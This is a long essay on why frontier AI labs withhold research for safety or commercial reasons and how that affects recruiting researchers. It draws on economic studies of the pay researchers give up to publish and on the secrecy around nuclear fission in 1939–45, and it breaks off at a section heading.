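# Safety-motivated secrecy at AI labs and the recruitment of top researchers

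## What AI labs withhold and how researchers can respond

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They compete for a small pool of machine-learning researchers, most of whom trained in a field with a strong habit of open publication. A scientist's reputation rests on published work, which other scientists check, build on, and use to decide whom to hire and fund. A lab may nonetheless judge that a result is dangerous to release, because someone could use it to do harm or because it would speed up a technology that nobody yet knows how to control. The lab then asks the researcher not to publish, although scientific careers usually depend on publishing.

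Companies' openness about their research was fairly short-lived. Hemmadi (2024) recounts in *Publish or profit* that US technology firms hired many academic computer scientists in the mid-2010s and let them go on publishing. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the models behind ChatGPT. Richard Socher, chief executive of the AI firm You.com, told Hemmadi that before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, "everyone was publishing, in all the major labs, all the time". Firms grew more guarded afterwards. In Hemmadi's account, the main reason was that ChatGPT had shown that selling models could be profitable.

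Labs hold back more than papers. In 2024 the Toronto company Cohere was withholding training data and some performance improvements. ServiceNow, which sells business software, published less about technology it was building into products, and replaced its own datasets with public ones when it did publish. Labs may also keep whole models internal. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether labs would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected labs to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. These are predictions from a small sample, but one participant called internal-only use "a big risk factor, because there's just less information".

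### Information hazards

The usual term for the danger is "information hazard", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". In Bostrom's terms, specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard, while a general idea without the details creates an idea hazard. Pointing to a potent fact in the open literature creates an attention hazard, because it shortens an adversary's search through countless ways of doing harm.

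Bostrom's clearest examples involve weapons. The blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb is a data hazard. The idea of using nuclear fission for a bomb is an idea hazard, because a well-prepared team can work out the rest. Even a demonstration that such a bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone will copy it.

In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had reported new findings that weaken some of the encryption already in use, but it did not elaborate. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, declined to name the affected algorithms or to say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Even naming the algorithms might be an idea hazard, because it would show attackers where to look.

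The harm from publishing AI training research is less direct. A method that makes models cheaper to train, or more capable, does not itself build a bomb or break a code, but publishing it gives it to every developer, careful or careless, and leaves everyone less time to work out how to control the resulting models. Anthropic gave METR a reason of this kind in November 2026. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models and reviews developers' risk reports, had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove confidential material that "could accelerate other AI developers".

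Bostrom wrote that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of the information far outweigh the harm. Another response is to do less of the research. He imagined a country with a great military lead that keeps inventing weapons. If it cannot guard its secrets well enough to stay more than about one generation ahead of its rivals, its work may only speed up weapons development on both sides. An AI lab that worries about acceleration could likewise do less research. If it instead continues the research and keeps the results secret, it also preserves its lead, which is one reason a lab's motives are so hard to read.

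### Motives, and why outsiders cannot tell them apart

Safety-motivated secrecy means withholding results because releasing them could help others do harm or speed up a dangerous technology. Commercial secrecy is meant to keep competitors from profiting from the results. A government may also keep a result from rival states for national security, and any organisation may hide what would embarrass it.

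Bostrom's catalogue of information hazards covers all of these motives. It includes technology that endangers everyone, information that strengthens an enemy or a competitor, and embarrassment that damages a firm's brand. So a lab that calls something an information hazard has not yet said whom the secrecy protects. By Bostrom's definition, a leaked trade secret is an information hazard for the firm that loses it. He conceded that the line between general and adversarial dangers is somewhat vague and that one technology may pose both.

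Anthropic's wording to METR shows how hard it is to separate safety motives from commercial ones. Releasing information that could "accelerate other AI developers" might hasten a dangerous race, and it might also erode Anthropic's lead, so the company could be withholding it for either reason or both. By Hemmadi's account, Cohere held material back for "both business and safety reasons". In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered why Anthropic had not released a model that it called Model 2. He thought it plausible that the model was a specialised tool for internal work, that it was too dangerous, or that Anthropic worried it would accelerate others. A reader outside the company has little means of telling which explanation is right.

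Part of the problem is that no one can check the claim that a result is too dangerous to publish without seeing the result. Staff are often in little better a position than outsiders, because a lab that restricts who sees a finding also restricts who can judge the reason for hiding it. Whitehouse, a senior official at a close ally of the NSA, told journalists that the question of why the details were not public was "for NSA". Bostrom himself advised some suspicion of policies that restrict information, writing that they have "often served special interests" and quoting the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose power comes chiefly from their access to secrets.

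An outside reviewer can partly make up for a lab's secrecy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) records that Anthropic shared a private version of its August 2026 risk report with METR. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's published review, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Readers can therefore learn that information is missing and how much it matters, but they have only Anthropic's word for why it was redacted.

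### The instruments

Ways of restricting publication can be ranked only roughly from mild to severe, because a review with an unlimited veto can hurt an author more than a short embargo.

- Prepublication review. An employer or an agency checks a manuscript before its author may publish it. If the reviewers are quick and look only for a short list of dangerous details, the author loses little. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes a state version, in which high-risk organisations and researchers would submit results to a verification authority first.

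- Embargo. A finished paper waits for a fixed time. The author keeps the paper but may lose priority if another group publishes in the meantime. Labs delay products in a similar way: OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released its model GPT-4.

- A ban on certain topics. Here the subject decides, whatever the result. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, so no official has to rule on each new finding. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 works case by case: the government can issue a secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose the content of a patent application. A visible ban has a cost of its own, because it advertises the subject. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried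 to ban it.

- Compartmentalization. Each worker receives only the information that his or her own task requires. A researcher under this rule loses colleagues down the corridor as well as readers outside. *Verifying Restrictions* adds physical measures for controlled research, among them secured rooms without personal devices and monitoring software on work machines.

- Confidentiality agreements that outlast the job. These follow researchers to the next employer and limit what they can tell it about their own past work. Some contracts add a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism even where no secret is involved. Google's employees sign one for life, according to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. In early November 2026 a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce it against people who criticise Google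 after leaving.

### What a researcher can do about it

The simplest response is to accept the terms, as thousands of people have done by taking jobs at labs that publish only part of their work. Besides a salary, researchers at OpenAI get access to models months ahead of anything the public can use, as Chandar and Frazier (2026) point out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*.

Other researchers may ask for more money to keep their results secret. Economists call this extra pay a wage premium for not publishing, and they have tried to measure it. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, puts the 2025 pay packages of the most sought-after researchers at frontier labs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It is unclear how much of that, if any, pays for secrecy, since the labs were also bidding against each other for rare skill.

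A researcher can also stay and protest. Curi describes OpenAI employees who say they helped turn the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. But rules on confidential information can limit protest. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that OpenAI fired three researchers on 1 October 2026, saying they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three dispute that account and that OpenAI denies firing them for speaking out.

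Departures are easier to count than other responses, but a tally of departures from secretive labs would include researchers who left for reasons other than publication rules. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left Google DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the Israeli government and the Pentagon. She told Breese that she had always been prepared for the company to fire her but that a lawsuit from Google was a different kind of risk.

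People who never apply are even harder to identify, because most of them don't announce their choice and they don't appear in any lab's records. Chandar and Frazier are unusual in having announced their choice to stay away in print. They worry first that society will lose the expertise to govern AI as professors and students leave universities.

Finally, a researcher can do the work elsewhere, at a university, a rival firm or an open project. This is the most damaging response to safety-motivated secrecy, because the result comes out anyway and the lab also loses the researcher. In AI, the cost of computing power makes moving the work harder. Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research arm, told Hemmadi in 2024 that open models lagged further behind proprietary ones in multimodal work, which combines text with images and other formats, than in language alone. She attributed this to multimodal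 models arriving after the labs had started to share less. Cost could also explain some of the difference. If she was right, some of the withheld work moved elsewhere slowly or not at all.

Nine cases, from the nuclear physicists of 1939 to Anthropic today, can be compared on which of these responses researchers chose, what research moved elsewhere, and whether the arrangement lasted. Researchers who left soon after a new rule may have gone for money, politics or a better project, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the rule caused them to leave.

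### Whether secrecy and recruitment conflict

One argument that secrecy conflicts with recruitment is that the best researchers are scarce and have the most other offers, so they can refuse terms that weaker candidates would accept. Anyone can check published papers, and they stay on a researcher's record in later jobs, whereas a new employer has to take secret work on trust. Higher pay does not fill the gap that secret work leaves in that record. A lab also cannot easily persuade a doubtful recruit that giving up publication serves safety, because outsiders can verify so little. Firms seem to know that openness attracts people. ServiceNow's vice-president of research told Hemmadi that his group helps prove to potential hires that the company is serious about AI. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) goes further, arguing that labs submit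 their most significant technical work to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, because peer review confers legitimacy. "Most significant" is probably too strong, given what Hemmadi found firms withholding, but a company that cared only about secrecy would submit nothing.

Even so, researchers have kept joining labs as the labs have grown more secretive. Chandar and Frazier write that friends and colleagues have left posts at prestigious universities, including their own. On the figures they cite, AI agents at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour, and someone who wants to be where the discoveries happen may accept leaving a few papers unpublished. How much researchers give up also depends on how much a lab withholds. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that labs could publish the evidence for their safety claims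 while protecting hazardous or proprietary details, much as drug companies publish trial protocols and data on adverse events but keep their synthesis routes secret. Some scientists also want secrecy. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how, before the state imposed secrecy, physicists around Leo Szilard withheld results that could have hastened an atomic bomb, and a researcher who fears a technique today may prefer an employer who will keep it quiet. The disputes that Curi reports from 2026 concern political donations, the Pentagon and safety practices, not the right to publish. However, all of this evidence comes from people who took or held these jobs, so it leaves out anyone whom secrecy deterred from the start.

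## What publishing is worth to researchers

Since the late 1990s, economists have tried to measure the wage premium for not publishing. They have mostly studied life scientists choosing between ordinary research jobs, where secrecy protects profits, so their figures apply to AI labs only by analogy.

### Comparing offers made to the same person

The best-known estimate comes from the economist Scott Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*. Stern saw two reasons why a firm might let its scientists publish. Scientists may value taking part in open science and accept lower pay for the chance. The firm may also gain, because staff who publish hear about discoveries early and judge them better, and the scientists may bargain for a share of that gain. The taste for openness lowers pay at open firms, while the scientists' share of the gain raises it. In simplified notation, Stern's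 wage equation is:

wage = a × [b + S × (f × g − t)]

Here a is the scientist's ability, b is ordinary productivity, and S is 1 at a firm that allows open science and 0 elsewhere. Openness raises productivity by g, the scientist receives a share f of that gain, and t is the taste for open science. Open firms pay less when t is larger than f × g.

Able scientists earn more in any job and also gain more prestige by publishing, so firms that expect to hire them have more reason to allow publishing. This can hide the pay cut that scientists accept in order to publish. Suppose a strong biologist could earn $100,000 in a secret job or $75,000 in an open one, while a weaker biologist could earn $72,000 or $54,000. Each would give up a quarter of the higher salary to publish. But if the strong biologist takes the open job and the weaker one takes the secret job, a salary survey would show $75,000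 for the open job and $72,000 for the secret one, as if publishing required no pay cut.

Stern got round the problem by comparing what different employers offered the same person at the same time, which was possible because many biologists receive several offers before they accept one. Between June 1998 and June 1999 he surveyed 107 biologists with doctorates, who had received 223 offers in total. He dropped jobs outside research and people with only one offer, which left 66 people with 166 offers. The salary analysis used 123 of those offers, which averaged about $62,000 a year.

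The table gives his main estimates. Each coefficient is a difference in the logarithm of salary, and the standard error in brackets shows how uncertain it is.

| What Stern compared | Pay when the job allows publishing | Coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Offers across different people | 3% higher | 0.03 (0.18) |
| Offers to the same person | 24% lower | −0.27 (0.11) |
| Same person, adjusting for type of employer, bonus, stock options and promotion prospects | 16% lower | −0.18 (0.10) |
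| Same adjustments, without university and postdoctoral jobs | 13% lower | −0.14 (0.08) |
| Same person, adjusting only for other research conditions | 6% lower | −0.06 (0.11) |

Across different biologists, salary offers have almost no relation to permission to publish. Among offers to the same biologist, those that permit publishing are lower by an amount Stern rounds to 25%. The two results differ because the biologists themselves varied so much. Although all of them held doctorates, employers offered a biologist at the 25th percentile nearly 40% less than the median biologist, and one at the 75th percentile nearly 40% more.

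### An estimate that rests on about ten offers

The 24% estimate is very uncertain because more than 90% of the offers allowed publishing. Only about ten did not, and those count towards the same-person estimate only if their holders also had an offer that allowed publishing. The 95% confidence interval runs from a discount of about 5% to one of nearly 40%, and the discount shrinks as Stern accounts for other features of the jobs.

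Stern's other measures of scientific freedom vary more across the offers. Just under half the offers let the biologist continue an existing research project, and those offers paid the same person about 22% less, though the gap narrowed once he accounted for the type of employer. The strongest incentives to publish were associated with pay roughly 20% lower than the weakest, even outside academia. When Stern put all these conditions into one model, most of the pay discount for continuing a project remained, but most of the discount for permission to publish disappeared. The conditions tend to occur together, so a sample this small cannot reliably separate their effects. But the evidence that scientists accept lower pay for control over their work is stronger than the evidence that they accept it for permission to publish in itself.

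In the 2004 journal version, also called *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern reached the same conclusion and again warned that it depends on comparing offers made to the same person. Williams (2015) goes through the paper's assumptions in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides for an MIT economics course. For example, the rejected offers must have been as serious as the accepted ones, and people with several offers must resemble people with one. She notes that Stern checked both and found the groups similar, and that the sample is small.

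Other work suggests that a good part of any raw pay gap comes from differences in who chooses which job. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) reports that the pay gap between academic and industrial scientists narrows from 28% to 13% after adjustment for self-selection and personal characteristics.

### People who would give it up for nothing

Scientists also differ in how much they value publishing, which an average discount does not show. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. Over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give up publishing without extra pay. Some candidates would refuse to give it up at virtually any price.

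Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence* asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at firms that differed only in their publishing rules. The difference between a person's answers is that person's premium. The jobs were hypothetical, whereas Stern's biologists held real offers. But the survey method gives a figure for everyone, including people who see publishing as a burden, while Stern's gives one only for the few who had both kinds of offer.

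A secretive firm may pay little or nothing for its secrecy if it can recruit from the third of scientists who do not mind it. But those who mind most tend to be the ones a firm most wants. In the 2014 survey, candidates who rated their own ability highly asked for more to give up publishing, as did those at top-tier institutions. Self-rated ability is a weak measure, although training at a top institution is harder to exaggerate. *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, a 2011 working paper by Sauermann and Roach, adds that able life scientists expect higher pay whatever the publishing rules. They therefore cost more than other recruits even if they can publish, and more still if they cannot. *The Price of Silence*, which the two economists wrote before anyone was offering scientists nine-figure pay, concludes that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without offering them the chance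 to publish.

How much pay scientists would give up to be able to publish also depends on why they want to. They would give up more if they want recognition from peers or want to contribute to society, and less if they care more about money. Other scientists publish because papers lead to better-paid jobs, and Sauermann and Roach suggest that they may accept less pay now but ask for more later, or leave.

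An AI lab may be able to satisfy some of these motives without releasing its results. A researcher who publishes for the good of society might accept secrecy if persuaded that release would do harm, though the surveys did not cover this. Someone who wants recognition can get part of it in other ways, such as social media posts that build a reputation without revealing a method. Curi reports that AI companies let their top researchers post on X fairly freely, to share triumphs and disparage rivals.

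### What studies of AI researchers add

Ten years ago, AI researchers in industry talked about publishing much as Stern's biologists did. All those interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) still cared about it, though some at start-ups doubted they could focus on it. They understood that companies allowed publishing partly to attract other researchers, and many in the field took Apple's silence as a sign that its machine-learning research was not very advanced.

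*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) surveyed 254 recent graduates of top US doctoral programmes in AI, about 11% of those contacted. Between 64% and 70% called each of four things extremely important in a job: growth opportunities, colleagues and culture, interesting technical problems, and the ability to pursue their own research interests. About half said the same of salary. The survey did not ask about publishing, but the high rating for pursuing one's own research interests fits Stern's finding on control over projects.

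AI researchers' career choices are better evidence of what publishing is worth to them than their statements. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census employment records. It compared those who left universities for industry with similar researchers who moved between academic jobs. Three years later, those who had moved to industry earned 63% more than the comparison group, while their output of papers had fallen by about 65%. Their patents rose more than sixfold, so some of their findings still became public.

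The higher salary came with different work, better computing and a different employer, so the 63% cannot be read as a wage premium for not publishing. The moves in that comparison also took place between 2004 and 2018, when the large AI labs still let their staff publish. The researchers' publication output nevertheless collapsed, which suggests either that many of them did not much mind publishing less or that their new jobs left them little time for papers. Neither explanation shows how they would have reacted to a ban.

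Papers also help people early in their careers get better-paid jobs. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied about 18,000 authors making their first submission to ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes referees' reports on both accepted and rejected papers. This let them compare accepted authors with rejected authors whose papers had earned similar ratings. An acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology firms by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Part of researchers' apparent taste for publishing is therefore the hope of a better job, and a researcher who already has the best job on offer may need papers less. Secrecy may even help a lab keep its staff, since rivals cannot easily spot talented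 researchers who don't publish.

Five years after joining one of those firms, researchers published about 46% fewer AI papers than they would have if their output had followed the pattern of colleagues who took tenure-track posts. Miserocchi and colleagues caution that people may have published unusually heavily just before moving, which would exaggerate the fall. But the firms' recruits produced more of the most highly cited AI papers after moving, so a job in industry in those years did not prevent researchers from contributing to the field's published work.

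The strongest academics also left for industry. *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. It found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers with average citations ten years into theirs. This figure reflects demand as well as willingness, because firms wanted these people most. Firms were also not yet asking many of them to stop publishing.

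### When the offer is $250 million

Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, both in 2015 dollars. Pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Schneier and Sanders mention a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher during the 2025 competition over pay.

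A quarter of Stern's average offer is about $15,000 a year, and a quarter of the 2021 figure for the top 1% is about $485,000. Meta's reported offer works out to $62.5 million a year, roughly a thousand times Stern's average. A quarter of Meta's offer is $15.6 million.

Whether the last figure means anything depends on whether researchers value publishing as a share of salary or as a fixed sum. Stern's data cannot settle this, because he got similar results with salaries in logarithms and in plain dollars, and all his offers came from the ordinary market for biologists. If publishing is worth a fixed sum, even ten times what Stern found, pay on Meta's scale far exceeds it. If it is worth a share of pay, the most sought-after researchers would give up millions a year to keep publishing. This is more plausible because another $15 million matters less to someone who is already rich, and because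 Stern cites earlier research in which people who can earn more take more of their reward as good working conditions.

How much pay sways a researcher depends on the gap between the offers they hold. An offer of $62.5 million a year would probably win over nearly everyone on a university salary. But the most sought-after researchers can choose among several labs that all pay enormously, so they can decide on other grounds. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, from August 2026, lists what they say they want besides money: computing power, influence over what gets built, and freedom to pursue their preferred technical approach. In the 2020 survey, access to computing was among the least important considerations. Several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep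 top researchers.

Publishing is missing from those lists. Perhaps elite researchers no longer care much about it, or perhaps they have stopped asking because every leading lab now restricts it. If all the labs have similar rules, researchers can't use one lab's offer to get better publishing terms from another, and pay data will show no premium for accepting the rules, however much people dislike them. A lab that loosened its rules might learn how much researchers value the right to publish.

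According to Axios, some researchers think they have limited time left to earn a premium for their skills, because AI systems may eventually do much of the work of building new models. Some also want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a possible stock market listing. A publication record benefits a career over decades, so researchers who expect to be well paid for only a few more years have reason to choose higher pay now.

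A lab that keeps research secret to protect the public could have trouble with the recruits it attracts. Sauermann and Roach found that people who care more about money ask for less extra pay to give up publishing, so jobs that bar it will tend to attract them. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about recruits who come for the money rather than the mission. Such recruits are also easier for a rival to hire away, and they would take what they know with them.

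## Nuclear physicists, 1939–1945

Physicists who studied nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, accepted secrecy twice during the Second World War. In 1940, those in the United States agreed among themselves to keep sensitive fission papers out of the journals. They were afraid that Nazi Germany would use their results to build a bomb. Commercial motives played little part, because the physicists had no product to protect. From 1943, many of them moved to Los Alamos, a closed laboratory in New Mexico, to design the atomic bomb. Established scientists got no higher rate of pay there.

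### Szilard's appeal

In a chain reaction, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) traces the idea of keeping such work secret to the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who began looking for a chain reaction in 1933 and feared from the start that it would lead to a bomb. Szilard patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and found secrecy alien. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money, so he had trouble persuading colleagues that his motive was safety even though he had no employer.

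News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, who had moved there, urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men believed they were being cautious. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play the possibility down, while Szilard wanted to assume it would work and take precautions.

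On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a fission group in Paris, that a cable might follow if the New York physicists agreed to restrict publication. Two days later Fermi told Joliot by letter that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, Joliot's team decided that the New York physicists had dropped the idea, and in March it reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

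Fermi and Szilard's group had found the same thing and already sent its papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold them back. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. After the French note appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. He also thought the Americans could still persuade Joliot to stop publishing by withholding their own results, because they would see his and he would not see theirs.

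Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf then drafted a fuller plan, which Weisskopf cabled to Paris on 31 March. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that the submission date would show who was first, but the journals would delay printing. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he agreed to the plan.

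Joliot first cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. After one more exchange he replied, "my opinion is to publish now". Weart pieces together the reasons from the recollections of Joliot's team. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. He and his colleagues thought that a bomb was many years off, that nuclear power was a nearer prospect, and that they might struggle to raise money to develop it if others published first. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. An American news agency had wrongly reported that the Carnegie group found the neutrons before the French team, which suggested that the important facts were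 already leaking.

In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the US government released in August 1945, Smyth attributed Joliot's refusal more simply to one letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart's account is probably more reliable because he worked from the cables and from interviews with people involved. According to Weart, only the groups in New York and Paris were then doing this kind of experiment, so one more agreement might have been enough for the plan to work. The French, however, assumed that laboratories everywhere were working on the same question.

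In April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). By Weart's account, the paper prompted official research programmes in Britain and Germany and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The Columbia physicists also released their own papers. Szilard's plan could have kept only the data secret, because the basic idea, an idea hazard in Bostrom's terms, was already public. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, finds that in 1939 it was common knowledge that a bomb of enormous power had come closer.

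### The Breit committee

War broke out in Europe in September 1939, and scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was still neutral, and its journals went on publishing almost as before. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to act. He also proposed extra pay for young physicists who held back papers, because not publishing "means a sacrifice which he should not be asked to make" without compensation when a physicist has yet to build a reputation. This was in effect the wage premium that Stern tried to measure almost sixty years later. The committee did very little. At its meeting in April 1940, Admiral Harold Bowen suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

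Szilard (1940) asked John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, to have the printer hold one of his papers until Szilard sent a telegram releasing it. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Anderson lost more than a famous physicist would have, and nobody compensated him for it.

Fermi and Anderson had also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist who had given up on secrecy a year earlier, then asked Fermi to keep the result quiet, and Fermi did. Later in 1940, German scientists wrongly measured carbon as absorbing too many neutrons and turned to heavy hydrogen, of which they never obtained enough. Weart thinks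 that publishing the figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can test that, but of the results the physicists withheld, this one seems the most likely to have mattered.

Voluntary restraint still failed when authors did not recognise a hazard. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. At Szilard's urging, Turner had the journal delay it. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reporting the first step of the process Turner had described. They had not seen any connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

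Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, had meanwhile found a better mechanism in censorship, which he proposed at a meeting of the academy's National Research Council. The council set up a committee on publications and made him chairman of a subcommittee on uranium. Editors sent Breit any fission paper they had doubts about. He circulated it to the other members, who included Pegram, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner, and told the editor whether to print it. The subcommittee showed the sensitive papers it withheld to a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors he expected to publish these papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit.

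Participation was voluntary, a feature that academic cryptographers later copied in their dealings with the National Security Agency. Smyth praised the scientists' "complete cooperation". The arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945, but by then there was almost nothing to review because most American physicists had gone into war work.

### Why physicists agreed in 1940

Joliot refused in 1939 even though Weisskopf's cable offered a guarantee of priority, so such a guarantee cannot explain why Breit succeeded in 1940. Joliot's group was worried mainly about what its rivals would do. By the summer of 1940, its rivals in Britain and Germany had stopped publishing, and France had fallen. Breit needed only American physicists to agree, and nearly all their important papers passed through Tate's office.

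Breit also had more standing than Szilard. Weart thinks the French might have taken the 1939 plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. When Breit approached editors in 1940, he was a member of the National Academy acting for its research council. In *Gregory Breit* (1975), an interview, Breit recalled leaving Szilard off his list of correspondents because some people were prejudiced against Szilard. He also recalled that some members had doubted the need for censorship, and that one of them, Lee DuBridge, later told him he had been right. None of the physicists to whom Breit showed papers had official clearance, but he trusted them.

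The war also changed minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". According to NIST's *World War II Research*, a history of the US standards bureau, control of the journals took effect only after Hitler invaded Denmark and Norway. It is hard to separate the effect of the war from that of the lack of competition, since the war had also stopped competitors from publishing. The committee never had to maintain secrecy for long while an ambitious foreign group was still publishing, which is the problem that defeated Szilard in 1939.

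The physicists eventually got their papers published. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes a list of 18 letters and articles that Tate prepared for the *Physical Review* in March 1946. It included two papers reporting the discovery of plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues had submitted in January and March 1941. Tate had consulted the authors, who all wanted to publish, and many of the papers, including the two on plutonium, appeared in April 1946. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so they still received credit after a five-year delay. They had reason to expect this in 1941, when physicists assumed that the secrecy would end with the war.

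### How silence alerted the Soviet Union

Physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission within a year of its discovery, so it was easy to notice when they stopped. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, searched foreign journals for papers on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, a US science library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on the subject for two years. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging a Soviet programme. The Nuclear Museum says he also wrote to the physicist Igor Kurchatov that year.

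The Soviet Union had other warnings besides Flerov's letters. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography, records that the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, when Soviet intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project. He then worked on the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949. It is unclear how much his inference sped up that work, because Stalin also had spies. Publication may have alerted the Soviet Union too. Weart suggests that the French paper of April 1939 perhaps prompted Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium.

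Robert Oppenheimer, the theoretical physicist who directed Los Alamos, also worried that the absence of well-known physicists from the *Physical Review* might reveal to the enemy what they were working on. He said so in a May 1943 letter to Wolfgang Pauli, who was at Princeton, printed in his *Letters and Recollections* (1980). He suggested that Pauli write papers and publish them under the names of Oppenheimer, Teller and other bomb physicists, with their permission. Pauli replied that he needed his few results to show his funders that he was working, and that the trick would not fool anyone.

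The lack of new fission papers was revealing because physicists had been publishing so many. If they had agreed to withhold their results in early 1939, before those papers appeared, the later silence would have been less noticeable to Flerov.

### Recruiting for a military laboratory

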